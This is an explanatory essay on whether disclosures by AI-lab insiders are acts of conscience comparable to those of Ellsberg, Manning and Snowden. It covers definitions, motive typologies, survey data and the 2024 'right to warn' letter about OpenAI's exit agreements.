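# Are AI lab leaks acts of conscience like national-security whistleblowing?

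## What counts as a leak, and how can its motive be judged?

In recent years, employees of frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have signed open letters about the dangers of their work, resigned with public warnings and talked to reporters without permission. Labs have fired some people for alleged leaking. Admirers compare some of these insiders to Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, and Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013. A less flattering view is that they broke their contracts for the ordinary reasons that people in large organisations talk to the press.

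Choosing between these views requires knowing what each person disclosed, why, and at what risk. People use "leak" and "whistleblowing" for acts that differ in all three respects, so everyday usage is a poor guide.

### Leaks, whistleblowing, open warnings and theft

A leak is a disclosure of non-public information that the organisation holding it did not authorise, whatever the motive. Scholars have no settled definition. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the law professor David Pozen uses a narrower one for government, in which an insider gives confidential information to a journalist outside any formal process and expects to stay anonymous. The broader definition is more useful here because the comparison includes people who put their names to what they released. Examples from the AI industry include disclosures by unnamed insiders collected by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers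 at AI companies. According to one account, OpenAI cut the safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days.

It can be hard to tell whether anyone authorised a disclosure. Governments also place stories in the press on purpose, and journalists call these plants. Pozen argues that much of what passes for leaking in Washington is somewhere between a leak and a plant, and he coins the word "pleak" for it. A company executive who anonymously describes next month's product to a reporter, with a colleague's informal approval, is in much the same position. A reader who sees only "people familiar with the matter" cannot know whether the story was a leak, a plant or something in between.

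Whistleblowing differs from leaking, though the two often overlap. *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli, gives the standard definition of whistleblowing as disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations "that may be able to effect action". A complaint to an internal ombudsman, a regulator or a newspaper therefore counts. Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, raised concerns inside the company about violent and harmful output from its AI image generator before he went to regulators and the public. By this definition he was a whistleblower from his first internal complaint, even though he had not leaked anything at that point.

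Near and Miceli leave out theft, embezzlement, and suggestions for doing legitimate things better. They say nothing about why the person speaks. Other writers include the motive. A definition that appears in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* limits the word to people who release non-public information "as a moral protest". Near and Miceli's version is better, although the moral-protest definition matches what most people admire in whistleblowers. Anyone who adopts the moral-protest definition has to settle the motive before using the word, and the motive is what is in dispute in the AI cases.

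An open warning is a public statement of concern that an insider can make without revealing secrets. One example is the 2024 "right to warn" letter, in which current and former lab employees asked for more freedom to speak about risk.

Theft of secrets means taking confidential information for one's own benefit or a third party's. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Department of Justice said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen thousands of pages about Google's AI technology to benefit China. In August a federal judge threw out part of the conviction, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge rejected the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand.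 According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and saw no proof that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. After an eleven-day trial, the judge and jury thus disagreed about whom Ding had meant to help. He is appealing the remaining convictions, MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

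### What makes information secret

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret because its release could harm national security. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 lets an authorised official classify information in a listed category, such as military plans or intelligence activities, if disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause damage to the national security". The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation that argues for stronger protection of leakers, points out that the official need not weigh that damage against the information's value to public debate. Officials themselves say that far too much is classified. J. William Leonard, who directed the office that oversees the system, testified in 2004 that half of all classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean said the same of three quarters of the classified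 material he had seen as chairman of the 9/11 Commission.

Companies have no such stamp, but they do have trade secrets, which are commercially valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that the law protects as its property. An AI lab's most valuable trade secret is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training methods are also trade secrets.

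Employers also use non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which a person promises not to reveal confidential information. Millions of US federal employees sign them too. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal describes Christopher Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability under such agreements. Wylie revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles.

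A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, even on the basis of public facts. If a lab publishes a safety commitment and then openly ignores it, a former employee who points this out reveals no secret but may still break the agreement. Non-disparagement agreements can therefore restrain open warnings as well as leaks, whereas non-disclosure agreements mostly restrain leaks.

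The contents of a secret matter as much as its legal form. A technical secret, such as model weights, training methods or a weapon design, helps someone build, copy or use a technology. A secret about conduct or risk concerns what an organisation did, promised or knew about danger, and helps nobody build anything. Trade secret law and classification rules can cover both kinds, but an insider may feel very differently about them. Much depends on perceived legitimacy, meaning the insider's belief that those who impose the secrecy have the right to do so and use it for a proper purpose.

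### Hess's list of reasons

Most writers on government leaks still use the list of motives that the political scientist Stephen Hess drew up in *The Government/Press Connection* (1984). Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?* later reprinted his descriptions from another of his books. Hess was writing about Washington officials, so the company equivalents in the last column are extrapolations.

| Type of leak | What the official wants | Inside a company |
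|---|---|---|
| Ego | To feel important by knowing something others do not | Likely: an engineer hints at an unreleased model |
| Goodwill | To build up credit with a reporter for later use | Likely among executives who deal with the press often |
| Policy | To help or hurt a proposal | Likely: a dispute over a release date or a safety test |
| Animus | To settle a grudge or embarrass someone | Likely after a lost promotion or a dismissal |
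| Trial balloon | To see how people react to a plan | Possible, but leaders who float a plan can usually authorise the disclosure |
| Whistleblower | To correct a perceived wrong when regular channels have failed | Possible wherever staff see a serious wrong |

Hess's list is incomplete. Pozen adds accidental leaks and leaks meant to weaken a rival faction within government. Hess also has no category for selling information, which is reasonable because he was classifying what officials tell journalists. But a company's technical secrets have buyers, so anyone who applies the list to AI labs has to add money as a motive.

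More surprisingly, Hess classes the Pentagon Papers, the documents that Ellsberg released, as a policy leak, meaning a pitch for or against a proposal. He keeps the whistleblower category for career staff who cannot correct a wrong from within. But someone can oppose a policy because they think it monstrous. Hess sorts leaks by what the leaker hopes to achieve, and conscience can motivate more than one of those aims. Early in the first Trump administration, Hess (2017), in *On administration leaks*, said that the new wave of disclosures did not really fit any of his categories, because civil servants were leaking out of a belief that the president was inexperienced and dangerous. AI insiders, too, often fear a danger but have no particular offence to report.

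Hess believed that ego was the most frequent cause of leaking, though perhaps not of the major leaks. In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, which Pozen describes, 42 per cent of the senior officials who replied had at some point thought it appropriate to leak to the press. The reasons they gave most often were to counter false or misleading information, to draw attention to an issue and to consolidate support. Few people will admit in a survey that they leaked to feel important, so these answers do not refute Hess. Pozen judges that the vast majority of leakers have no interest in reporting wrongdoing. If the same is true in companies, conscience should not be the default explanation for an anonymous story about an AI lab.

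### Five signs of motive

A disclosure is conscience-driven if an insider makes it mainly because they think silence would be wrong, and not for money, rivalry, revenge or status. Nobody can observe motive directly, but outsiders can look at five things: the reason the person gave and when they first put it on record, what they gained, what they knowingly gave up or risked, whether they tried internal or official channels first, and whether the material they released fits the reason they gave.

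A leaker's stated reason is more credible if they gave it before their employer accused them, because an accused person needs a defence. An objection emailed to a manager six months earlier is better evidence than an interview afterwards. But many sincere leakers will have no such email, because a message that shows good faith also helps an investigator find its author. According to AIWI, OpenAI built a tool that uses internal Slack messages and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information. Someone acting in bad faith can also create a paper trail. When a source is anonymous, the public usually has only a reporter's paraphrase of their reason.

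Personal gain is an imperfect test of motive. A payment from a competitor is strong evidence against conscience, but the absence of payment proves much less, because people can also leak out of ego or revenge, and Pozen observes that people who leak to the media do not tend to profit materially anyway. Many of the whistleblowers in AIWI's named cases went on to found non-profit organisations or kept working in the field, but an outsider cannot tell whether the prospect of that later career motivated the disclosure.

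Giving up a salary or risking prison is imperfect evidence of a leaker's sincerity, though it tends to impress people most. The sacrifice has to be made knowingly. If a leaker expected never to be found out, the punishment that follows is little evidence of what they were willing to give up. Vindictive people will also accept serious losses to hurt an enemy. And a leaker who risks little can still be sincere, because ordinary conscientious people weigh their chances of success and their safety. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80 per cent of respondents named the prospect of getting results as one of the two most important factors in deciding whether to report wrongdoing, and about 40 per cent named protection from retaliation.

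Trying internal or official channels first suggests that the person wanted the problem fixed more than they wanted publicity. In four of AIWI's six named cases, including Jones's, the person first raised the concern inside the company. Skipping that step may still be reasonable. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the official channels for US intelligence staff are better suited to isolated abuses than to complaints about whether a whole policy is lawful, when the people at the top approved that policy. An employee who believes that a lab's chief executive is the problem has a similar reason to doubt the lab's hotline. Conversely, someone with a grievance can file an internal complaint purely to gain leverage in a dispute.

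The last sign is whether the leaked material matches the leaker's stated reason. If an engineer says that a lab hid a failed safety test, one would expect the leak to include the test results and perhaps emails about them, but not source code or details of a colleague's divorce. A mismatch can be innocent, since a frightened person copying files in a hurry may not sort them, and some evidence of danger is itself technical. A leaker may also keep to relevant material out of self-interest, because releasing less may mean a smaller lawsuit. What appears in print reflects editors' judgement as well as the source's, since news organisations have often withheld sensitive details after officials objected.

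An early record of the leaker's reason and a close match between that reason and the leaked material probably deserve the most weight, because both are hard to arrange after the leak. What the leaker sacrificed deserves less weight than it usually gets. None of the five kinds of evidence can settle a case alone, and several are missing for most anonymous leaks.

They will also often conflict, because mixed motives are normal. Hess noted that a policy leak can double as an animus leak, since people who hold grudges against each other tend to disagree about policy too. The same happens at a company. An employee who has spent a year arguing that the chief executive is reckless will probably dislike him by the end of it. In that case the grudge grew out of the concern and isn't a rival explanation. Pozen adds that some motives are unconscious, so even an honest leaker may give an incomplete account.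 This is why the definition of a conscience-driven disclosure includes the word "mainly". A rough test is to ask whether the person would have spoken without the resentment, and then whether they would have done so without the worry. Sometimes the answer to both is yes, and then there is no fact about which motive was the real one.

### Conscience is not justification

Even if the evidence shows that someone leaked from conscience, the leak may not have been justified. That depends on what the public learned, who was harmed, how good the leaker's grounds were and whether a less damaging course was open. For example, an engineer might publish a lab's model weights out of a sincere belief that powerful AI should belong to everyone. If criminals then used the model to attack hospitals, the engineer's sincerity would not reduce the harm to patients, and nobody could recall the copies.

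The reverse case, a useful leak made out of resentment, is at least as familiar. Mark Felt of the FBI was Deep Throat, the anonymous source who helped two *Washington Post* reporters uncover the Watergate scandal. *Whither the whistleblower*, in The Spectator, describes him as "disgruntled". That one word is weak evidence of his motives, but even if he acted only out of resentment, the information was still true and the public had good reason to want it.

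Some lawmakers have drawn the same distinction. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds to believe that their report is true, whatever their motives. British law once required good faith but now applies a public-interest test instead, and people with mixed motives keep their protection, as JD Supra explains in *Does a whistleblower's motive matter*.

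Employers and the public are less careful to separate the motive from the warning. Near and Miceli open with an employee who tells the press that managers refuse to correct flaws at a nuclear power plant, and note that one possible response is to attribute the complaint to "sour grapes". The employee may well be bitter, but someone still has to inspect the plant. Motive does help predict what a person will do next. Someone who leaked to stop a particular danger has no obvious reason to reveal unrelated secrets, while someone who leaked for money has a reason to leak anything else that will sell.

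## What moved Ellsberg, Snowden and other national-security leakers?

People who call leaking an act of conscience usually have Daniel Ellsberg, Edward Snowden or Chelsea Manning in mind. All three explained their motives at length, and their enemies offered other explanations. This makes their motives easier to judge than those of an unnamed newspaper source, but harder than their admirers and enemies tend to suppose.

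### Daniel Ellsberg

In 1971 Ellsberg was a 40-year-old military analyst with a Harvard doctorate who had served in the Marines and worked for the Defense and State Departments. He supported the Vietnam War when he went there in 1965 but had since turned against it. According to Michigan Public's *The latest saga of revealed U.S. secrets stirs memories*, he was one of dozens of analysts who worked on the Pentagon's secret history of American involvement, and he had access to a copy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military. He and a colleague, Anthony Russo, smuggled out the 7,000 pages in sections and photocopied them at night over most of two years.

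Ellsberg said he leaked the Pentagon Papers because officials of both parties had lied about a war they knew they could not win. In October 1969, well before anyone accused him of a crime, he and five RAND colleagues signed a public letter calling for American withdrawal. He had also handed out leaflets at a peace vigil. He recalled in WNYC's *The Legacy of Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers* that he felt ridiculous there and imagined his Pentagon colleagues would think he had gone mad. He counted himself among the officials who had known about the deception and "kept their mouth shut far too long". Guilt over his own silence was therefore probably part of his motive, and that kind of guilt is very close to conscience.

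Ellsberg tried Congress first, hoping that senators who opposed the war would hold hearings or put the Pentagon Papers into the Congressional Record. He told WNYC that several members promised to help, but each backed off for fear of retaliation by the executive branch. One senator suggested *The New York Times*. Ellsberg had not complained inside the Pentagon, but the members of Congress he approached could have lawfully published the papers.

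Ellsberg said that he expected to spend the rest of his life in prison, and the charges against him carried up to 115 years. The judge dismissed the case in 1973, after the Nixon White House had sent burglars to Ellsberg's psychiatrist's office and sounded out the judge about becoming director of the FBI. The dismissal does not weaken the evidence that Ellsberg was willing to risk life in prison.

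What Ellsberg leaked also fits his reason for leaking it. The history covered decisions from 1945 to 1968, not current operations, and he kept back the volumes on peace negotiations. It ended before Richard Nixon took office, so the leak is hard to read as an attack on Nixon, although Nixon called him a thief. Ellsberg did want to change a policy, as Hess's label for the leak implies, but his reason was that he thought the policy was killing people for nothing.

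### Chelsea Manning

Manning was a 22-year-old army private who analysed intelligence at a base east of Baghdad. In early 2010 she copied more than 700,000 documents and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that published secrets from anonymous sources. The leak included army field logs from Iraq and Afghanistan, diplomatic cables from around the world, and a video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters journalists and several other people.

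Chelsea Manning gave her reasons in unusually unguarded online chats in May 2010, before her arrest. She told a hacker, who then turned her in, that the public could not make informed decisions without information. She also said she could have sold the material to Russia or China but thought it belonged in the public domain. She may have been flattering herself, but she was not preparing a defence. In 2013 she told her court-martial that she had hoped to start a debate about the military and foreign policy, which is consistent with the chats.

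Manning made little use of official channels. She told a superior that Iraqi police were detaining people for printing a critique of corruption, and his lack of interest helped turn her against the war. But there is no record that she took the field logs or the cables to an inspector general or to Congress. She told the court that she had approached *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* before WikiLeaks.

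It is unclear what penalty Manning expected when she leaked the files. She told a hacker that she could face life in prison or even execution, but only after she had sent them. At the time of the leak, WikiLeaks was promising sources that nobody would trace them. Prosecutions for leaking were also rare. The Knight First Amendment Institute counts only one Espionage Act conviction in the twentieth century for giving information to the press. Prosecutors use that 1917 law against leakers. A court-martial sentenced Manning to 35 years, but President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017, and she left prison after seven years.

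The case for Manning is weakest on whether her reason for leaking fits the material she leaked. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC), argues that Manning had no specific misconduct in mind and blames "ego, idealism, and lack of judgment". Herbig also dwells on Manning's distress at the time, including a struggle over gender identity, the end of a relationship and outbursts of anger at the base.

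Herbig is right about the breadth of the leak. Nobody can read 700,000 documents in a few months, so Manning cannot have judged each of them to be evidence of wrongdoing. But the helicopter video did show the kind of killing that she said had shocked her. Her distress helps to explain why she acted when she did, and perhaps why she was so careless, but it does not mean she had a different aim. She took no money, and she did not choose the files to hurt anyone she had quarrelled with. Manning probably acted mainly from conscience but judged poorly what it required of her.

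### Edward Snowden

Snowden worked on NSA computer systems in Hawaii as a contractor for Dell and then, from March 2013, as an analyst for Booz Allen Hamilton. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents he had given to journalists, starting with an order that made a phone company hand over its customers' call records. Four days later he identified himself as the source and said he could not in good conscience let the government destroy people's privacy with surveillance it had built in secret.

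The House Intelligence Committee backs the rival explanation. Its *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) announced a unanimous vote for a report that portrays Snowden as "a disgruntled employee who had frequent conflicts with his managers". The committee makes its case in *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Less than three months after joining the CIA in 2006, Snowden told its inspector general that his supervisor was targeting him unfairly. At his first posting, a supervisor recorded six counselling sessions in seven months about his behaviour. In Hawaii in June 2012, he installed a software patch that crashed several servers. When a manager sent round a sarcastic email, Snowden accused him of "evasion and finger-pointing" and copied in an executive several levels higher. He received a sharp reprimand on 22 June and apologised. On 12 July he began downloading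 classified files in bulk.

Snowden later said that his "breaking point" came in March 2013, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, gave Congress inaccurate testimony about surveillance. By then Snowden had been downloading files for eight months and had already contacted two of the journalists, Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras. Clapper's testimony therefore cannot be why he began, although it may have settled a decision he could still have reversed.

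The committee also disputes Snowden's account of the channels he tried. He told the European Parliament that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence that he had raised the legality or morality of surveillance with anyone in authority. It did find an email from April 2013 in which he asked NSA lawyers whether executive orders rank equally with statutes, a fair legal question but hardly a complaint. His defenders reply that a complaint would have been futile or dangerous. That may be true, but it would only mean he had a good reason not to complain.

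The committee's evidence also has serious weaknesses. Its staff did not interview Snowden or his NSA co-workers and supervisors. They spoke instead to intelligence officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers and supervisors. One recollection that reached the committee this way undercuts its conclusion. A co-worker from a posting around 2010, about two years before the row over the patch, remembered Snowden saying that the government had overreached on surveillance and had no legitimate business obtaining data from people's personal computers. Another colleague, however, recalled that Snowden had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work.

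The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics rejected the findings. The most detailed reply came from Barton Gellman, writing for The Century Foundation, a think tank. Gellman disclosed that he was one of the journalists who received Snowden's documents and that he was writing a book about him. He said four of the committee's six examples of Snowden's dishonesty were false. For instance, the committee said Snowden never earned a high-school equivalency diploma. Gellman cited the diploma's number and the state's test report, which he had seen and which showed a score of 3,550 when 2,250 was enough to pass. He conceded that Snowden, shortly before leaving for Hong Kong, had lied to his supervisor about needing time off for epilepsy treatment.

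Gellman's reply badly damages the committee's reputation for care, but it is less effective against the charge about motive because he does not discuss the reprimand or when the downloads began.

The documents the public saw match Snowden's stated reason better than the documents he took. The House Intelligence Committee says that the vast majority of what he removed had nothing to do with privacy or electronic surveillance. It puts the total at 1.5 million documents, though Gellman says intelligence chiefs had admitted they could only guess at the number. Snowden's software copied whole networks indiscriminately. He also searched the drives of people who were deciding whether to hire him, which looks like self-interest. But he wanted journalists to report on surveillance, not on his managers, and by August 2016 the press had published or mentioned less than 0.1 per cent of what the committee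 believes he took.

Snowden said in 2013 that he did not expect to see home again, and he has not. Prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and offences under the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia ever since and became a citizen there in 2022. He has kept little of the money he made from the affair. The Justice Department sued him over his 2019 memoir, *Permanent Record*, and won the right to the proceeds. The columnist Katrina vanden Heuvel called the lawsuit an "absurd act of spite" in *What the Godfather of Modern Whistle-Blowing Can Teach Us Now*.

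Snowden's row with his managers may well explain why he started copying documents in July 2012 and not a year later, but a grudge against a technical support manager does not explain why he would give up his life in the United States to expose the collection of phone records. His objection to surveillance seems to have come before the grudge, and it explains what he chose to make public. On balance, he seems to have acted from conscience, though his account of how he came to leak is less reliable than Ellsberg's.

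### Does it matter who the leaker is?

In *The Outside Man*, a 2016 article in *The New Yorker*, Malcolm Gladwell argued that Ellsberg deserved a respect that Snowden did not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group mentioned in the article, summarised his argument in order to attack it. Gladwell imagines a model leaker, "Daniel Snowberg", an NSA analyst with a doctorate in international relations. Snowberg finds one troubling court order, checks it with lawyers, takes it to a senator and only then gives it to *The Washington Post*. Gladwell saw Ellsberg as this kind of insider, who understood leaking as a tactic that officials use against one another. He saw Snowden, a community-college dropout who released a huge number of documents, as a "radicalized hacker".

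The group answered that it had tried Gladwell's path and found that it does not work. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, had documents showing that the company was copying internet traffic for the NSA. From 2006 the group took his evidence to several senators' offices but never met a senator. It sued AT&T, which persuaded the court to seal the documents as trade secrets. It also took Klein to Washington and got a few meetings with staff but no hearing. Little changed until Snowden's disclosures seven years later. Klein is only one case, and the group was his advocate, but his experience shows that an outsider who follows the approved steps may achieve nothing.

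Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer in prison for leaking to a *New York Times* reporter, also objected. In *Of Scarecrows and Whistleblowers*, he called Gladwell's distinctions and the reasons for them troubling.

Ellsberg rejected the contrast between himself and later leakers. The television commentators David Brooks and Jonathan Capehart revived it after his death in 2023, praising him for going to senators first and for staying to face trial. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which Ellsberg co-founded and on whose board Snowden served, replied that he had advised later leakers "don't go through channels", because a complaint only marks the complainant as a troublemaker. He called Manning his hero and kept backup copies of her files. He also argued in *The Washington Post* that Snowden was right to flee. Ellsberg had been free on bail before his trial and could speak to the public,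 but he thought a leaker in Snowden's position would be jailed until trial. The foundation is not neutral, but it is a good source for its co-founder's views.

Gladwell's contrast is only partly useful as a test of motive. Ellsberg went to Congress first and Snowden did not, which counts in Ellsberg's favour. A doctorate shows only that someone is educated. And if leaking really is something insiders do for advantage, then an insider's leak is more likely than an outsider's to be an ordinary policy leak or an attack on a rival. Gladwell's standards may identify people who know enough to judge what is safe to release, but that would help show whether a leak was justified, not why the person did it.

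### Leaks without a cause

People can risk leaking classified information without acting from conscience. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old Air National Guardsman in Massachusetts, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine to a group chat on Discord. A member of the group told reporters that Teixeira was no whistleblower and had wanted to keep his friends informed. Nobody in the chat could have corrected any wrong, and he seems not to have meant the documents to spread further. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and was sentenced to fifteen years in prison. Neither Ellsberg nor Snowden has served prison time for leaking. In Hess's terms, Teixeira's was an ego leak, or perhaps a goodwill leak aimed at teenagers instead of reporters.

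Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. In 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of documents about such tools, and in 2022 a jury convicted Schulte of leaking them. Prosecutors said he had acted in revenge after managers sided with a colleague in an office feud. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to forty years in prison, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse. WikiLeaks had said its source wanted a public debate about whether the CIA's hacking powers went too far, but Schulte denied being the source, so he never claimed that motive himself. His feud with colleagues and managers was on record before the leak. The documents were largely technical secrets, from which foreign governments could learn a good deal about how the CIA broke into computers.

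Snowden and Schulte both had quarrels at work and took huge quantities of data. Snowden differs mainly in that he stated a reason for leaking under his own name, had apparently voiced it before, and gave reporters material consistent with it.

Vanity is a more common motive than revenge, and it can be hard for the leaker to recognise. Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor and expert on North Korea, went to prison for thirteen months for telling a Fox News reporter about a secret intelligence report. Herbig recounts that Kim told the FBI the reporter had called him brilliant and "exploited my vanity", and that he signed a statement saying he was not a whistleblower. In a 2007 television interview, John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, confirmed that the agency had waterboarded a prisoner, and he both defended the technique and called it torture. By the time he went to prison for giving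 a reporter the name of a covert officer, he was, unlike Kim, describing himself as a whistleblower, in his case against torture. His opposition may have become sincere, but he was late to take a clear position.

### Motives in larger samples

Individual cases are memorable partly because they are unusual. Herbig's study is the fourth in a series that PERSEREC began in 1992 with a study of 117 American spies. It covers 209 people who committed espionage-related offences from 1947 to 2015. In this edition, those offences include leaks to the press, illegal exports and economic espionage. Researchers coded each person's motives from published sources and identified the sole or main motive.

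| Main motive | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion, thrills or recognition | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total people** | **68** | **74** | **67** |

Money was the most common main motive in every period, but its lead had almost disappeared by the last. About a third of offenders had more than one motive in the first period, and about two thirds did in the last. The absence of payment is weak evidence of motive. Of the 94 people who received nothing, 46 had been caught before they could hand anything over. Only 24 had not sought money and had acted from ideology or "divided loyalties", meaning a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States.

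None of this shows how many leakers act from conscience, because the coding scheme has no category for that motive. A person who leaked to stop an illegal programme would have to be classed under divided loyalties, disgruntlement or a wish for recognition. Also, only seven of the 209 people were leakers, while most were spies who passed secrets to foreign governments. The data leave out Snowden, because no court has tried him, and Ellsberg, because Herbig wrongly says that nobody prosecuted him.

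Her descriptions of the seven leakers are more informative than the table. Five of them, including Manning, strongly objected to something they had seen at work. Five enjoyed playing the expert for people who wanted their knowledge, and three belong to both groups. Matthew Diaz, a navy lawyer at Guantanamo Bay, was one of the objectors. In 2005 he mailed the names of 551 detainees to a civil-rights lawyer, hidden in a valentine. The Supreme Court had recently ruled that the detainees could challenge their detention, and Diaz thought the government was illegally keeping lawyers away from them. At his sentencing he said he was ashamed of having sent the names anonymously. Diaz had a reason of conscience and still tried to avoid the penalty, a common combination among leakers.

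Seven people are too few to generalise from, and these seven are not typical leakers. From 2005 to 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department, which identified fourteen suspects and indicted none of them. Officials who routinely leak for advantage may be better than a distressed private or an indignant lawyer at avoiding attention, or may have more powerful friends.

Surveys can reach people who never came to a prosecutor's attention. In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) analysed a 2010 survey of US federal employees, which 42,020 of the 71,970 people invited had answered. Of the respondents, 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity in their agency in the past year. The researchers compared 1,764 who had reported it to someone with authority to act with 1,312 who had told nobody. They grouped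 the survey questions into fourteen factors and estimated how each changed the odds of reporting, holding the others constant.

Concern for people outside the organisation had the largest effect. Each point on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32. Of the employees in the comparison, 57 per cent had reported, and a one-point rise in concern would increase that to about 64 per cent. Loyalty, which here meant worry about harming the agency or colleagues or seeming disloyal, lowered the odds by about 12 per cent a point. Fear of reprisal had no measurable effect on whether people had reported, though it affected what they said they would do in a hypothetical case. But employees who attached more importance to anonymity and protection were less likely to have reported.

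These effects are modest, and the survey may overstate them. People answered the questions about their values after deciding whether to report, so those who had spoken up may have described themselves too favorably. One question asked whether they were unafraid to "go to bat for the rights of others" even if they were ridiculed, which is close to asking whether they would blow the whistle. Dungan and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 150 American workers, who answered the questions about values before they knew that whistleblowing was the subject. Only concern for others and loyalty predicted willingness to report, although this time the wrongdoing was imaginary. When the same workers guessed what drives whistleblowers, they ranked concern for others ninth out of fourteen, which suggests that people may be too quick to look for a selfish explanation.

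The survey also oversimplifies loyalty. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) suggest that whistleblowers may be loyal to something more abstract than the group around them. Snowden has said that his oath was to the Constitution, not to secrecy, and someone who thinks that way can betray an employer without feeling disloyal.

Most of the wrongdoing in the federal survey was waste, and the results do not separate out leaks of classified information. The closest evidence is a comparison of 1,405 people who reported only inside their agency and 359 who went outside, to the police, Congress, a union or the news media, among others. At least three quarters of the second group had also reported internally. The two groups did not differ measurably in moral concern. Employees who thought their organisation fair, or who had learned from it how to report wrongdoing, were more likely to report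 only internally. Someone who thinks an agency unfair may distrust its complaints office or may simply resent the place, and the survey data cannot be used to distinguish these explanations.

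## What moved the signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter?

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff speak publicly about risk. Reporters called them whistleblowers, although the letter contained no secrets. Some signatories have since explained their reasons in posts, interviews and Senate testimony, so their motives are easier to judge than those of most AI insiders.

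### OpenAI's exit agreements

The letter grew out of a dispute over the agreements OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. These barred them from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper made these terms public on 17 May 2024. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a clause that covers "derogatory" statements as well as defamatory ones, so a former employee could probably have breached it by telling the truth.

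Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI and resigned in April, had drawn attention to the agreement by refusing to sign it. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he confirmed his refusal on 11 May on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He said the equity he had given up was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

The day after Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Someone then leaked hundreds of pages of exit paperwork to Vox, which found two cases in which OpenAI had given people only seven days to sign. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk, which is hard to reconcile with his claim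 that he had not known. Whoever gave Vox the paperwork was a leaker, but the papers exposed OpenAI's conduct and would not have helped anyone build a model.

By the end of May, OpenAI had promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release most former employees from it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, realised that he could now criticise OpenAI but still could not admit that he had promised not to. He recounts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, a blog post that collects reactions to the affair, that he asked OpenAI's HR department for permission to mention it. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law. Any AI lab could still ask its staff to sign a similar clause.

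### What the letter asked for

Eleven of the thirteen signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. The other six, four current OpenAI employees and two former ones, signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

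The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have financial reasons to avoid oversight and need tell governments very little. Employees could hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they focus on illegal acts and many AI risks are not yet regulated. The signatories therefore asked companies to commit to four principles:

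1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous process through which current and former staff can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public too, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
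4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

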